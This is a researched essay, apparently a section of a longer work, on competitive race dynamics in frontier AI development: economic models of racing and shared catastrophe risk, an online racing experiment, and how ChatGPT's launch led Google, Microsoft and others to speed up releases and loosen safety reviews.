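In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as in the two-lab game, low risk sustains racing and high risk rules it out. Their model also has a middle range, which the two-lab game lacks, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of their numerical examples, this range runs from 0.5 to 1 and the hazard is 0.9. If its rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit by racing from the start and 0.3396 by slowing down, so it races. It would slow down if it expected the rival to catch up and then pace alongside it. In this range, an advance that persuades rivals that its developer will never hold back could cause a race even if the technology were no safer than before.

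"Safer" can also mean two things that have opposite effects here. An AI that is less likely to cause a disaster lowers the hazard, which favors racing, while one that helps people learn how to make AI safe raises g, which Fudenberg and Koh show favors pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and g = 0.5, both racing and pacing are possible in their example. Raising g to 0.75 halves the cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5, and rules out racing. Christiano's agents, which work in readable steps, might lower the hazard by failing less often and raise g by being easier to study. A developer could better defend such a design by showing that it speeds up safety research.

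Openness about progress helps more in this model than in the 2013 one. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep new AI models secret for a fixed time, pacing became harder to sustain in part of the middle range, because a firm could build a bigger lead before its rival noticed. In the 2013 model, a team learns its rivals' strength and makes one gamble. Here, a firm can respond by racing if its rival stops pacing, and that prospect keeps both firms pacing.

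### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to quantify the reasons for racing. Gan models three labs during a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

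The labs have two main reasons to go faster than they would if they decided together. First, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A lab with a year's lead over two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Second, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab weighs only the threat to its own stake when deciding how fast to go. Gan compares this race with a common rule under which all three labs use the share that maximizes their combined expected payoff.

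| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

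Racing increases how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole takeoff) by only 0.25 percentage points, to make up for receiving profits a month later. For a racing lab, it has to reduce the hazard by 8.3 points, 7.5 of which are due to the contest for the prize.

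The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first, because the contest and the labs' failure to count the full danger from their own research multiply each other's effects. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If the labs already counted the full danger, removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. The average over both orders is 65%.

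An advance that attracts new competitors can do harm even if the existing ones ignore it. In Gan's main version, labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability when there are two of them and 95% when there are four. That version assumes that adding labs doesn't change the total danger if the research share stays the same. If each additional lab instead brings its own danger, every lab may do less research as competitors are added, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

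### How far rivals follow one lab

Gan also models what happens if one of the three labs slows to the common-rule level by itself. The other two respond, though much less than one for one, by cutting their capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would come from all three slowing down.

Smaller changes may have no such effect. When a rival speeds up slightly, a lab's chance of winning falls. The lab then has less to lose in a catastrophe, so it is more willing to hurry. But an extra month's lead may also improve its chances by less, which makes hurrying less worthwhile. In Gan's model, the first effect is always stronger with two labs, so each speeds up when the other does. With three evenly matched labs, rivals speed up in response only if the prize is worth more than three times the value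 each lab keeps whether or not it wins. That threshold rises to eight times with four labs and fifteen times with five. Below it, rivals ease off when one lab speeds up.

Gan's baseline is exactly on the three-lab boundary, so a small advance by one lab initially does not change how fast the others go. The objection to accelerating a safer kind of AI depends on rivals speeding up in response, and in this model they are less likely to do so when there are many competitors and when a losing lab still has a valuable business.

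### Why audits alone leave the race running

On 29 September 2026 the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

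Gan argues that audits won't slow the race, because a month's lead is worth as much to a company after the audits as before. To model the most that audits might achieve, he assumes every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety. The racing labs then put the remaining 75% into capability, up from 50%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, so the audits could be well worth having. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would bring that chance down to 4%.

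Faster development also partly offsets the benefit of better safety research. If the labs learned 25% more from the same safety research effort, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept to their old speed. Because they respond by speeding up, it falls only to 66%, so risk compensation cancels about a quarter of the gain. These labs were already racing, so they still end up safer, as happened in the two-lab game when h fell from 20% to 10%.

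Gan does not model the audits themselves, though an auditor who could delay a release until a lab fixed a problem would affect speed directly. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would not by itself give auditors that power.

In Gan's model, only a common rule or complete openness slows the labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab published every finding about capabilities at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research added. This result does not by itself justify publishing an advance in the safer kind of AI, because it requires all the labs to publish everything immediately. A single lab that publishes while others keep their work private gives them its findings and gets none of theirs in return. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

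### How much rests on assumed numbers

The 18 months in Gan's comparison is an assumption taken, like the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to match. The finding that the contest supplies most of the pressure to race therefore follows largely from the assumed speed of the race. The 69 months is calculated by the model, but it depends on those inputs and on a fairly low discount rate of about 3% a year. The calculation also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting.

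Some conclusions depend more on the inputs than others. If the takeoff lasts 36 months when labs race, a common rule lengthens it to 84 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65% to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behavior, because the labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability even with no prize for arriving first. That is awkward because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, although those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff.

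The model also fails to fit takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. Each lab in it picks one share of computing power and keeps to it throughout, so none can react to a rival's breakthrough. Gan's figures are best read as an illustration of how the incentives combine, since they are poor forecasts of how many months a particular launch would gain or lose.

### An experiment on falling behind

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up online volunteers and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately earned them more money. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The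 player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on their group. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. After seeing early results, the researchers added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This looks like mild risk compensation, with people acting somewhat less safely because the danger was much lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted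 for nationality and other characteristics. The groups were poorly matched, with about 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This fits the idea that one developer's recklessness makes its rivals more reckless, though Fernández Domingos and Han found it in an exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed.

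The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both had played Safe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. In a simpler analysis of all situations together, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it.

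Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these associations may not be causal. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behavior came from competition and how much from the higher pay for choosing Unsafe. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas Gan's labs race partly because they endanger one another. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake in a task lasting about 20 minutes. A company that sees a rival's launch decides over months whether to move staff, buy chips or shorten its testing, and may have to answer to customers, investors and regulators.

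## What did the launch of ChatGPT set off at Google and other companies?

Within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu had announced their own chatbots. Much of this work had started before ChatGPT appeared, so the dates alone don't show how much the launch changed. But reporters have since seen internal slides, heard recordings and talked to dozens of employees, so we can separate some of the launch's effects from the companies' existing plans.

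### A launch hurried by a rumor

In June 2026 The Indian Express published a Reuters account of how OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT, based largely on four people familiar with the matter. During 2022 some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. OpenAI considered releasing the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November, OpenAI heard rumors that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with a promise to put safety first, was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

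If this is right, the rumor brought the launch forward by three or four months. The sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier, while the two companies were feuding in public, so their account may be neater than what happened. It is compatible with OpenAI's own explanation. A belief in iterative deployment could explain why OpenAI was willing to release an unfinished chatbot, but not the two-week deadline.

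A company trying to beat a rival to market is a poor stand-in for one that sincerely wants a safer kind of AI to come first. A developer with that goal might launch more quietly, or publish its safety methods and withhold the product. This difference matters less for judging Google's reaction, because Google was responding to a popular product that would have been about as threatening whatever OpenAI's reasons for releasing it.

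In one way, the rumor fits the racing objection better than the launch does. Anthropic presented itself as the careful developer and was holding its chatbot, Claude, back from the public at the time, but OpenAI sped up after hearing that such a chatbot existed. So a safety-minded company can apparently hurry a rival without releasing anything. However, Anthropic was building much the same kind of AI as OpenAI, so the episode is little evidence of how rivals would react to a different and safer paradigm.

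OpenAI also failed to foresee the reaction. The night before the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, predicted no more than one popular Twitter thread. More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, which surprised OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*. Anyone who plans to advance a safer kind of AI without alarming competitors also has to predict the reaction, and may be just as wrong.

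### What Google had kept to itself

Google already knew the technology behind ChatGPT. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design ChatGPT is built on, in 2017. In 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena but judged it too risky to release. A later chatbot, LaMDA, had been available to consumers in a limited form through an experimental app since August 2022. In December 2022, New York Times reporters Grant and Metz wrote that Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT.

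Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, made a similar point in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He thought the technology underneath ChatGPT wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta had, but that OpenAI had an advantage because it had been releasing its models for two years and learning from public feedback.

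Google waited partly out of caution and partly out of self-interest. O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, recounts an interview with Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, four weeks before ChatGPT came out. Ghahramani said it would not be responsible, at that stage, for Google to let people mass-produce text and images without controls. Chatbots also confidently stated falsehoods, and a single wrong answer from Google could expose it to legal claims that a page of links would not.

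Chatbots could also hurt Google's advertising business, which brought in more than 80% of its revenue, because someone who gets a complete answer has little reason to click on an ad. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out of its ethical AI team in 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticizing large language models, thought the company had simply lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

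In the two-lab game, a valuable existing business made labs more careful. Google's search business seems to have had a similar effect until ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It then became a reason to hurry, since people might start asking ChatGPT their questions instead. Race models often assume that a lab keeps its existing business whether or not it wins, so a launch that threatens that business can provoke a much bigger response than those models would predict.

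### The code red

After ChatGPT launched, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, and the company's whole agenda changed in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had a team preparing slides for a meeting about product safety. On a Friday afternoon, he told them the agenda had changed and they would have to spend the next few days making new slides. Walker now had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives that normally urged caution, to go along with the new plan.

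The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut. At a company-wide meeting around the same time, employees asked whether Google was falling behind despite having similar technology in-house (9to5Google, 2022). Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had more "reputational risk" than a start-up, so it was moving more conservatively. Pichai said Google had "a lot" planned in this area for 2023, according to CNBC's report of the meeting, reposted by Newsio (2022).

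Later in December, Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with abuse of Google's products) and other groups to build and release AI products before a conference in May.

Sources disagree about who declared the code red. A January article in The New York Times, which Deccan Herald reprinted, named Pichai. In March he denied it, and The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) attributed the order to "someone in management". Search Engine Journal quotes his denial but adds that he confirmed urging teams to move fast. The dispute matters little, because the reassignments are documented either way.

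Pichai also invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, back to the company's discussions. They held several meetings with executives in December 2022. They approved plans for chatbot features in the search engine and proposed some of their own. Slides from the time show that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of search with a chatbot.

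Several of the 20 projects in the slides were already in the works before ChatGPT launched, among them a feature for trying on clothes, a video summarizer and a program that writes code. The slides also included the third version of the app through which Google had been offering LaMDA. Employees had been sending memos in favor of a chatbot in search for years. ChatGPT seems to have changed how much attention these projects got from Google's leaders, how many people worked on them and when they were due.

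Citing Bloomberg, The Decoder reported that by March Google had expanded the instruction and wanted generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in every product with more than a billion users within months. One employee described the result as "throwing spaghetti at the wall". But a Google spokesperson said the company had mainly encouraged employees to test its AI products internally, and that most staff were not spending extra time on AI. Both accounts could be true, since Google has well over 100,000 employees.

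### Bard

In late January 2023, CNBC reported that one of Google's AI teams had been asked in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Google responded on 6 February, when Pichai (2023) announced a chatbot called Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*. It would go to trusted testers first and to the public within weeks.

The announcement is mostly remembered for an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken the first one years earlier. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the project, later told Wired that this was "an innocent mistake," according to Quartz. But the mistake suggests that Google was in a hurry, since the claim was easy to check and the product was meant to answer questions.

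Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes Pichai as saying that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out.

A chief executive has an obvious reason to say that his company was only a few months behind, but there is a little support for the claim. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, told The Washington Post that Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of that year. But Google announced Meena in 2020 and never released it, so its chatbot plans could evidently slip for a long time. A delay of months seems more likely than one of years, mainly because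 Microsoft was about to launch a chatbot in its own search engine and Google would have had to respond to that anyway.

Bard also shows that a company can respond without making its AI more capable. Google's first response changed what the public could use much more than what the company could build, because Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a model Google already had. In March, Pichai admitted that the company had put "a souped-up Civic" into a race with more powerful cars, and promised to replace the model with a stronger one, PaLM.

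Later products took longer. Fortune (2023) reported in April on Project Magi, an overhaul of the search engine, and by July Google was testing a version of search that wrote out its answers but was slow and sometimes made things up. A later Fortune article saw the product as a sign of Google's quick recovery, but also reported that Pichai was still wary of errors in search, where a parent might be looking up a child's painkiller dose. Google unveiled its new model, Gemini, in December 2023, a year after the code red. Google would certainly have trained new models without ChatGPT, and these accounts don't show how much sooner Gemini arrived because of it.

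### The people whose job was to say no

The evidence that Google weakened its safety reviews is unusually good, because interviews by two newspapers agree with internal documents. The slides from the winter of 2022–23 described a fast track, the "green lane", that pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and other ethical problems to approve them sooner. Development teams would also find ways to conduct some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Altman mocked this on Twitter, writing that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase" and that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

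According to the slides, Google would prioritize factual accuracy and safety in the chatbot version of search. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation without necessarily preventing them.

*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 New York Times investigation, describes a recording of Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, telling her staff about a meeting of the review council. In her account, Walker told the executives that releasing AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and said "Let's get in line". Some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards.

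*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. It reports that Google scored products on several measures of readiness, and that in December Gennai told colleagues some of the thresholds could be lowered. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough to launch for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

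The dispute over Bard was sharper. Employees who tried it before the launch reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and that some of its scuba-diving answers could cause serious injury or death. In a note to an internal group, one called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to two people familiar with the process, she removed this recommendation from their report and played down the risks.

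Gennai disputes that description. She told The New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks they had missed. She also said the decision wasn't hers alone, because a group of senior leaders considered the analysis and approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A former employee later repeated the accusation in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, but this adds little evidence, since it comes from a single anonymous source who may also have talked to the other reporters. Whichever version is right, reviewers objected, their superiors overruled them and Bard came out within weeks.

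The employees who spoke to Bloomberg said Google became more willing to take risks with the December code red, and the slides support their account. But Google's review system was already weak before ChatGPT launched. The company required ethics reviews for research papers, cloud deals and sensitive areas such as biometrics, but not for most products. It had also forced out both leaders of its ethical AI team by February 2021. The responsible AI team lost at least three people in January 2023, but they were among about 12,000 whom Google and its parent company, Alphabet, laid off as the economy slowed.

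Some people at Google didn't think the old reviews were worth keeping. Before the code red, engineers sometimes struggled to get access to the company's best models, and some believed that fear of bad publicity had kept useful products off the market. Some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

The reviews dealt with bias, false information, harassment and dangerous advice. None of the accounts describes tests for the catastrophic risks that worry people who want a safer paradigm to come first, and a chatbot as weak as Bard posed little danger of that kind. The accounts do show that a rival's success led Google's executives to overrule people whose job was to slow products down. Executives might well be more careful with a truly dangerous system, because more would be at stake.

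### Microsoft had a head start

Microsoft began behaving as if it were racing before ChatGPT came out. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees wrote memos warning that a chatbot the company planned could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. That summer Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tried OpenAI's newest model, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it.

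On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had decided to challenge Google by the previous summer, months before ChatGPT existed, so it would probably have launched the new Bing in 2023 anyway. ChatGPT's popularity may have changed the date, and it certainly drew attention to the launch. Mollman (2023) reported that the speed of the launch surprised Google. Google was therefore reacting to Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

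Microsoft also meant to provoke a reaction. Neuron Makers, an anonymous web book, recounts that on the day of the Bing launch, Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. A company with a small share of the search market can set out to force the leader to respond, though arguments about racing usually treat a rival's response as an unwanted side effect. A developer who advances a safer kind of AI for good reasons may have partners with other aims, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money.

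Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is harder to attribute to ChatGPT's launch. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reports that Microsoft put in $10 billion in January 2023, less than two months after the launch. The investment extended a partnership that was more than three years old. ChatGPT's success must have made such a sum easier to justify, but Microsoft had already told every product team to use OpenAI's models, so it had good reason to secure its supply of them.

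The breakup of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team is similarly mixed evidence of a race. The team had trained product leaders and advised them on responsible design. Microsoft moved most of its members to other groups in October, a month before ChatGPT launched, and laid off the rest in mid-March, so a race set off by the launch can't fully explain the breakup. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

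An email from that month by Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, is better evidence of a change in attitude. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at such a moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that whoever launches first wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a highly decisive race. Companies act on how decisive they think a race is, so believing that weeks matter can make them cut corners even if the belief is wrong.

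### Meta, Baidu and the start-ups

Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released two language-model products in the months before ChatGPT. The first, a chatbot called BlenderBot, came out in August 2022. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe", for example by changing the subject when a user asked about religion. The second, Galactica, summarized scientific research. Meta withdrew it in November after three days of criticism over inaccurate and sometimes biased summaries.

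After ChatGPT's release, Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, according to one employee. This is thin evidence, because it shows that some staff wanted faster reviews but not whether they got them. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, said the company always tried to keep its reviews efficient but put making the right decisions first. LeCun's remark may point to a less visible effect. If people in the industry concluded that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was less restricted than BlenderBot, they had a commercial reason to restrict their own chatbots less, even if the review process stayed the same.

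Baidu announced in the same week as Google and Microsoft that it would launch a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March. *Search War!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, covers the three announcements together. The timing makes it very likely that ChatGPT influenced Baidu, although Baidu had been building Ernie language models since 2019. Much less public evidence exists about what happened inside Baidu than inside Google, so it is hard to say whether ChatGPT changed anything beyond Ernie Bot's launch date.

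New companies pose a different problem for the argument, because in Gan's model extra competitors can raise the danger even if existing ones don't react to them. Investors became keener on generative-AI start-ups in early 2023, even as tech companies were laying off staff. Meyer (2023) cites data from PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment, showing that the median generative-AI start-up was worth $90 million before new funding, up from $42.5 million in 2022. That comparison is based on nine deals, too few to measure the size of the effect.

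Many of the start-ups existed before ChatGPT. Researchers had already left Google to found Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and Inflection AI, some of them frustrated that Google wouldn't release what they had built. Google's caution had therefore created some of its own competitors, an effect of holding back that a model with a fixed number of labs leaves out. You.com and Perplexity were among the first to offer chatbot search. ChatGPT probably made the start-ups richer and brought in others.

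### New money or the same people?

Extra research matters more for timelines than hurried launches or lighter reviews, and it is the least well documented of the three. In July 2023 the finance chiefs of Alphabet and Microsoft told investors to expect higher capital spending. PYMNTS's *Microsoft vs. Google and the Battle for AI Cloud Infrastructure* quotes Alphabet's Ruth Porat as saying that opportunities in AI were the main reason. Microsoft's Amy Hood expected spending to rise every quarter.

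That money went into data centers and their equipment, which can either train new models or run existing ones for customers. A company that has just released a chatbot to millions of people needs a lot of computing power to answer them. The statements don't show how much went to each use or what the companies would have spent without ChatGPT. Microsoft had more than 11,000 organizations using its OpenAI service by then, so some of the increase was ordinary growth to meet demand.

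Much of Google's early response was reassigning existing employees. In its code red, Google told staff to shift time and resources to AI, the same winter that it cut about 12,000 jobs. Some of the people it moved came from research. Employees on the generative AI teams told Bloomberg they were pleased to be building products at last instead of being "just a research thing". Turning researchers into product developers could slow the search for new methods for a while, but it could also speed up that search later if the products earn money or supply useful feedback. Character.AI's founder, Noam Shazeer, said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time his company used user feedback to improve its chatbots.

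Before ChatGPT, Google had worked hard on language models for years and had some of the best in the world, so there is little sign that it was holding back on research. But it was clearly holding back on releasing them. ChatGPT's launch ended that restraint within weeks, while any effect on the pace of research would have been slower and harder to see.

### OpenAI's turn

On 1 December 2025, three years and a day after ChatGPT's launch, Altman declared a "code red" of his own to OpenAI's staff. Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier and put it straight into search and other products with billions of users. In his memo, Altman called it a critical time for ChatGPT. Goldman reports that he moved resources to improving the chatbot and delayed other projects, including advertising plans. He also said OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it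 had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, also reported the alert.

OpenAI can't have trained that model in a week, so it must have been nearly finished when Gemini 3 came out. The code red could at most have changed its release date and how hard people worked on the last stages. Bard was similar, since Google already had most of what it released. The accounts of the memo don't mention any loosening of safety reviews, but they do describe financial pressure that Google hadn't faced in 2022, because OpenAI was spending more than it earned and was counting on raising another $100 billion.

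The episode also counts against Schillace's belief that the first product wins. Google launched its chatbot nearly four months after ChatGPT, with a model that Google's chief executive compared to a Honda Civic, yet by late 2025 Google was the company causing alarm. ChatGPT still had more users then, with 800 million a week to Gemini's 650 million a month. By May 2026 Gemini had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). A few weeks' lead in early 2023 mattered much less than some executives thought when they overruled their reviewers to get it.

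Rivals sometimes change their research as well as their launch dates. In late 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. The move followed a technical advance, and it shows more directly than anything in the reporting on Google's code red that one developer's progress can change what another tries to build.

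## How much sooner did AI advance because of ChatGPT?

In early 2023, Christiano and Oliver Habryka debated how much ChatGPT had sped up AI, in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is the commenter who compared ChatGPT to $10 billion of extra investment, estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Neither claimed much precision, and Christiano said he hadn't thought much about his number.

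### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, including large companies' internal spending. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to have a $10 billion effect on investment, which he found easy to believe because it was the most successful AI product so far. When Reuters reported on 1 February that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

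Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He argued that anyone who credits ChatGPT with that much should also credit Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the invention of the transformer and many other causes, and that the total would far exceed the actual variation. He later conceded that this was partly a mathematical mistake. Independent causes sometimes push in opposite directions, so the correct method is to add their variances rather than the sizes of their effects. If a hundred independent causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical combined swing is √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion, rather than the $1 trillion that simple addition gives.

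Christiano also hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was counting. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of $200–500 billion, and Christiano accepted a rise of that size. He guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

Habryka thought each dollar of the $10 billion would do more harm than an average dollar of AI investment, perhaps three to five times as much, because more of the money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. He also saw a small chance that the launch had changed the race drastically, which raised his average estimate.

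A simple formula helps to compare these guesses. Suppose AI reaches a given level when yearly spending reaches a given amount, and spending grows by 50% a year. If a launch permanently raises spending by a fraction s, every later amount comes sooner, by as long as spending would have taken to grow by s anyway:

Time saved in years = ln(1 + s) ÷ ln(1.5)

| Lasting rise in spending | Time saved |
|---|---|
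| 2% | 18 days |
| 5% | 44 days |
| 20% | 164 days |
| 50% | 1 year |

By the formula, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks corresponds to a lasting rise in spending of roughly 1–3%, and Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks to a rise of about 6–13%. Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks for a 2–5% rise is lower than the table's. The formula assumes that money turns into progress at a constant rate, whereas he mentioned diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people, who are harder to hire quickly. The result also depends on how fast spending grows. If it grows by 70% a year, a 5% rise brings progress forward by 34 days.

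A short-lived rise in spending brings AGI forward by much less. Suppose spending is 5% higher for one year, and progress depends on everything the field has spent so far. The extra money pays for about 18 days of research at that year's pace. If AGI arrives five years later, yearly spending will have grown 7.6-fold by then, and the field will do the same amount of work in about two and a half days. This is consistent with Christiano's "less than a week".

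The answer also depends on which spending is counted. Another commenter doubted Habryka's figures because $50 billion of AI investment at each of four big companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company, even after allowing for equipment. The commenter guessed that the major companies together invested about $50 billion. Adding $10 billion to that total is a 20% increase, which is equivalent to more than five months under the formula.

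That holds only if the whole $10 billion went to those companies. Some of the money that ChatGPT attracted surely went to start-ups that put a chatbot on top of somebody else's model, which does little to bring AGI closer except by giving the model's owner more revenue. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to something other than frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Habryka tries to allow for this with a multiplier of three to five. Applied to a 2–5% rise, it gives an effective rise of 6–25%, or 7 to 29 weeks, so his own estimate is towards the low end of what his assumptions allow.

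### The fifteen weeks before GPT-4

Christiano thought GPT-4 would have given the world much the same shock if ChatGPT hadn't. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the shock forward by about 15 weeks.

How much this matters for AGI depends on how the awakening affected investors and rivals. They may respond to the best system they have seen, in which case spending would have been higher between the two launches and the same afterwards. Even if spending was 50% higher for all 104 days, the extra money would have paid for 52 ordinary days of research. By the earlier reasoning, that would bring AGI forward by about a week if it arrives five years later.

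The other possibility is that the launch set the timing of everything that followed. Companies need time to win over their boards, order chips and build data centers. If each step follows the last after a fixed delay, the whole build-up happened 15 weeks sooner. AGI could then also come up to 15 weeks sooner, which is close to the top of Habryka's range.

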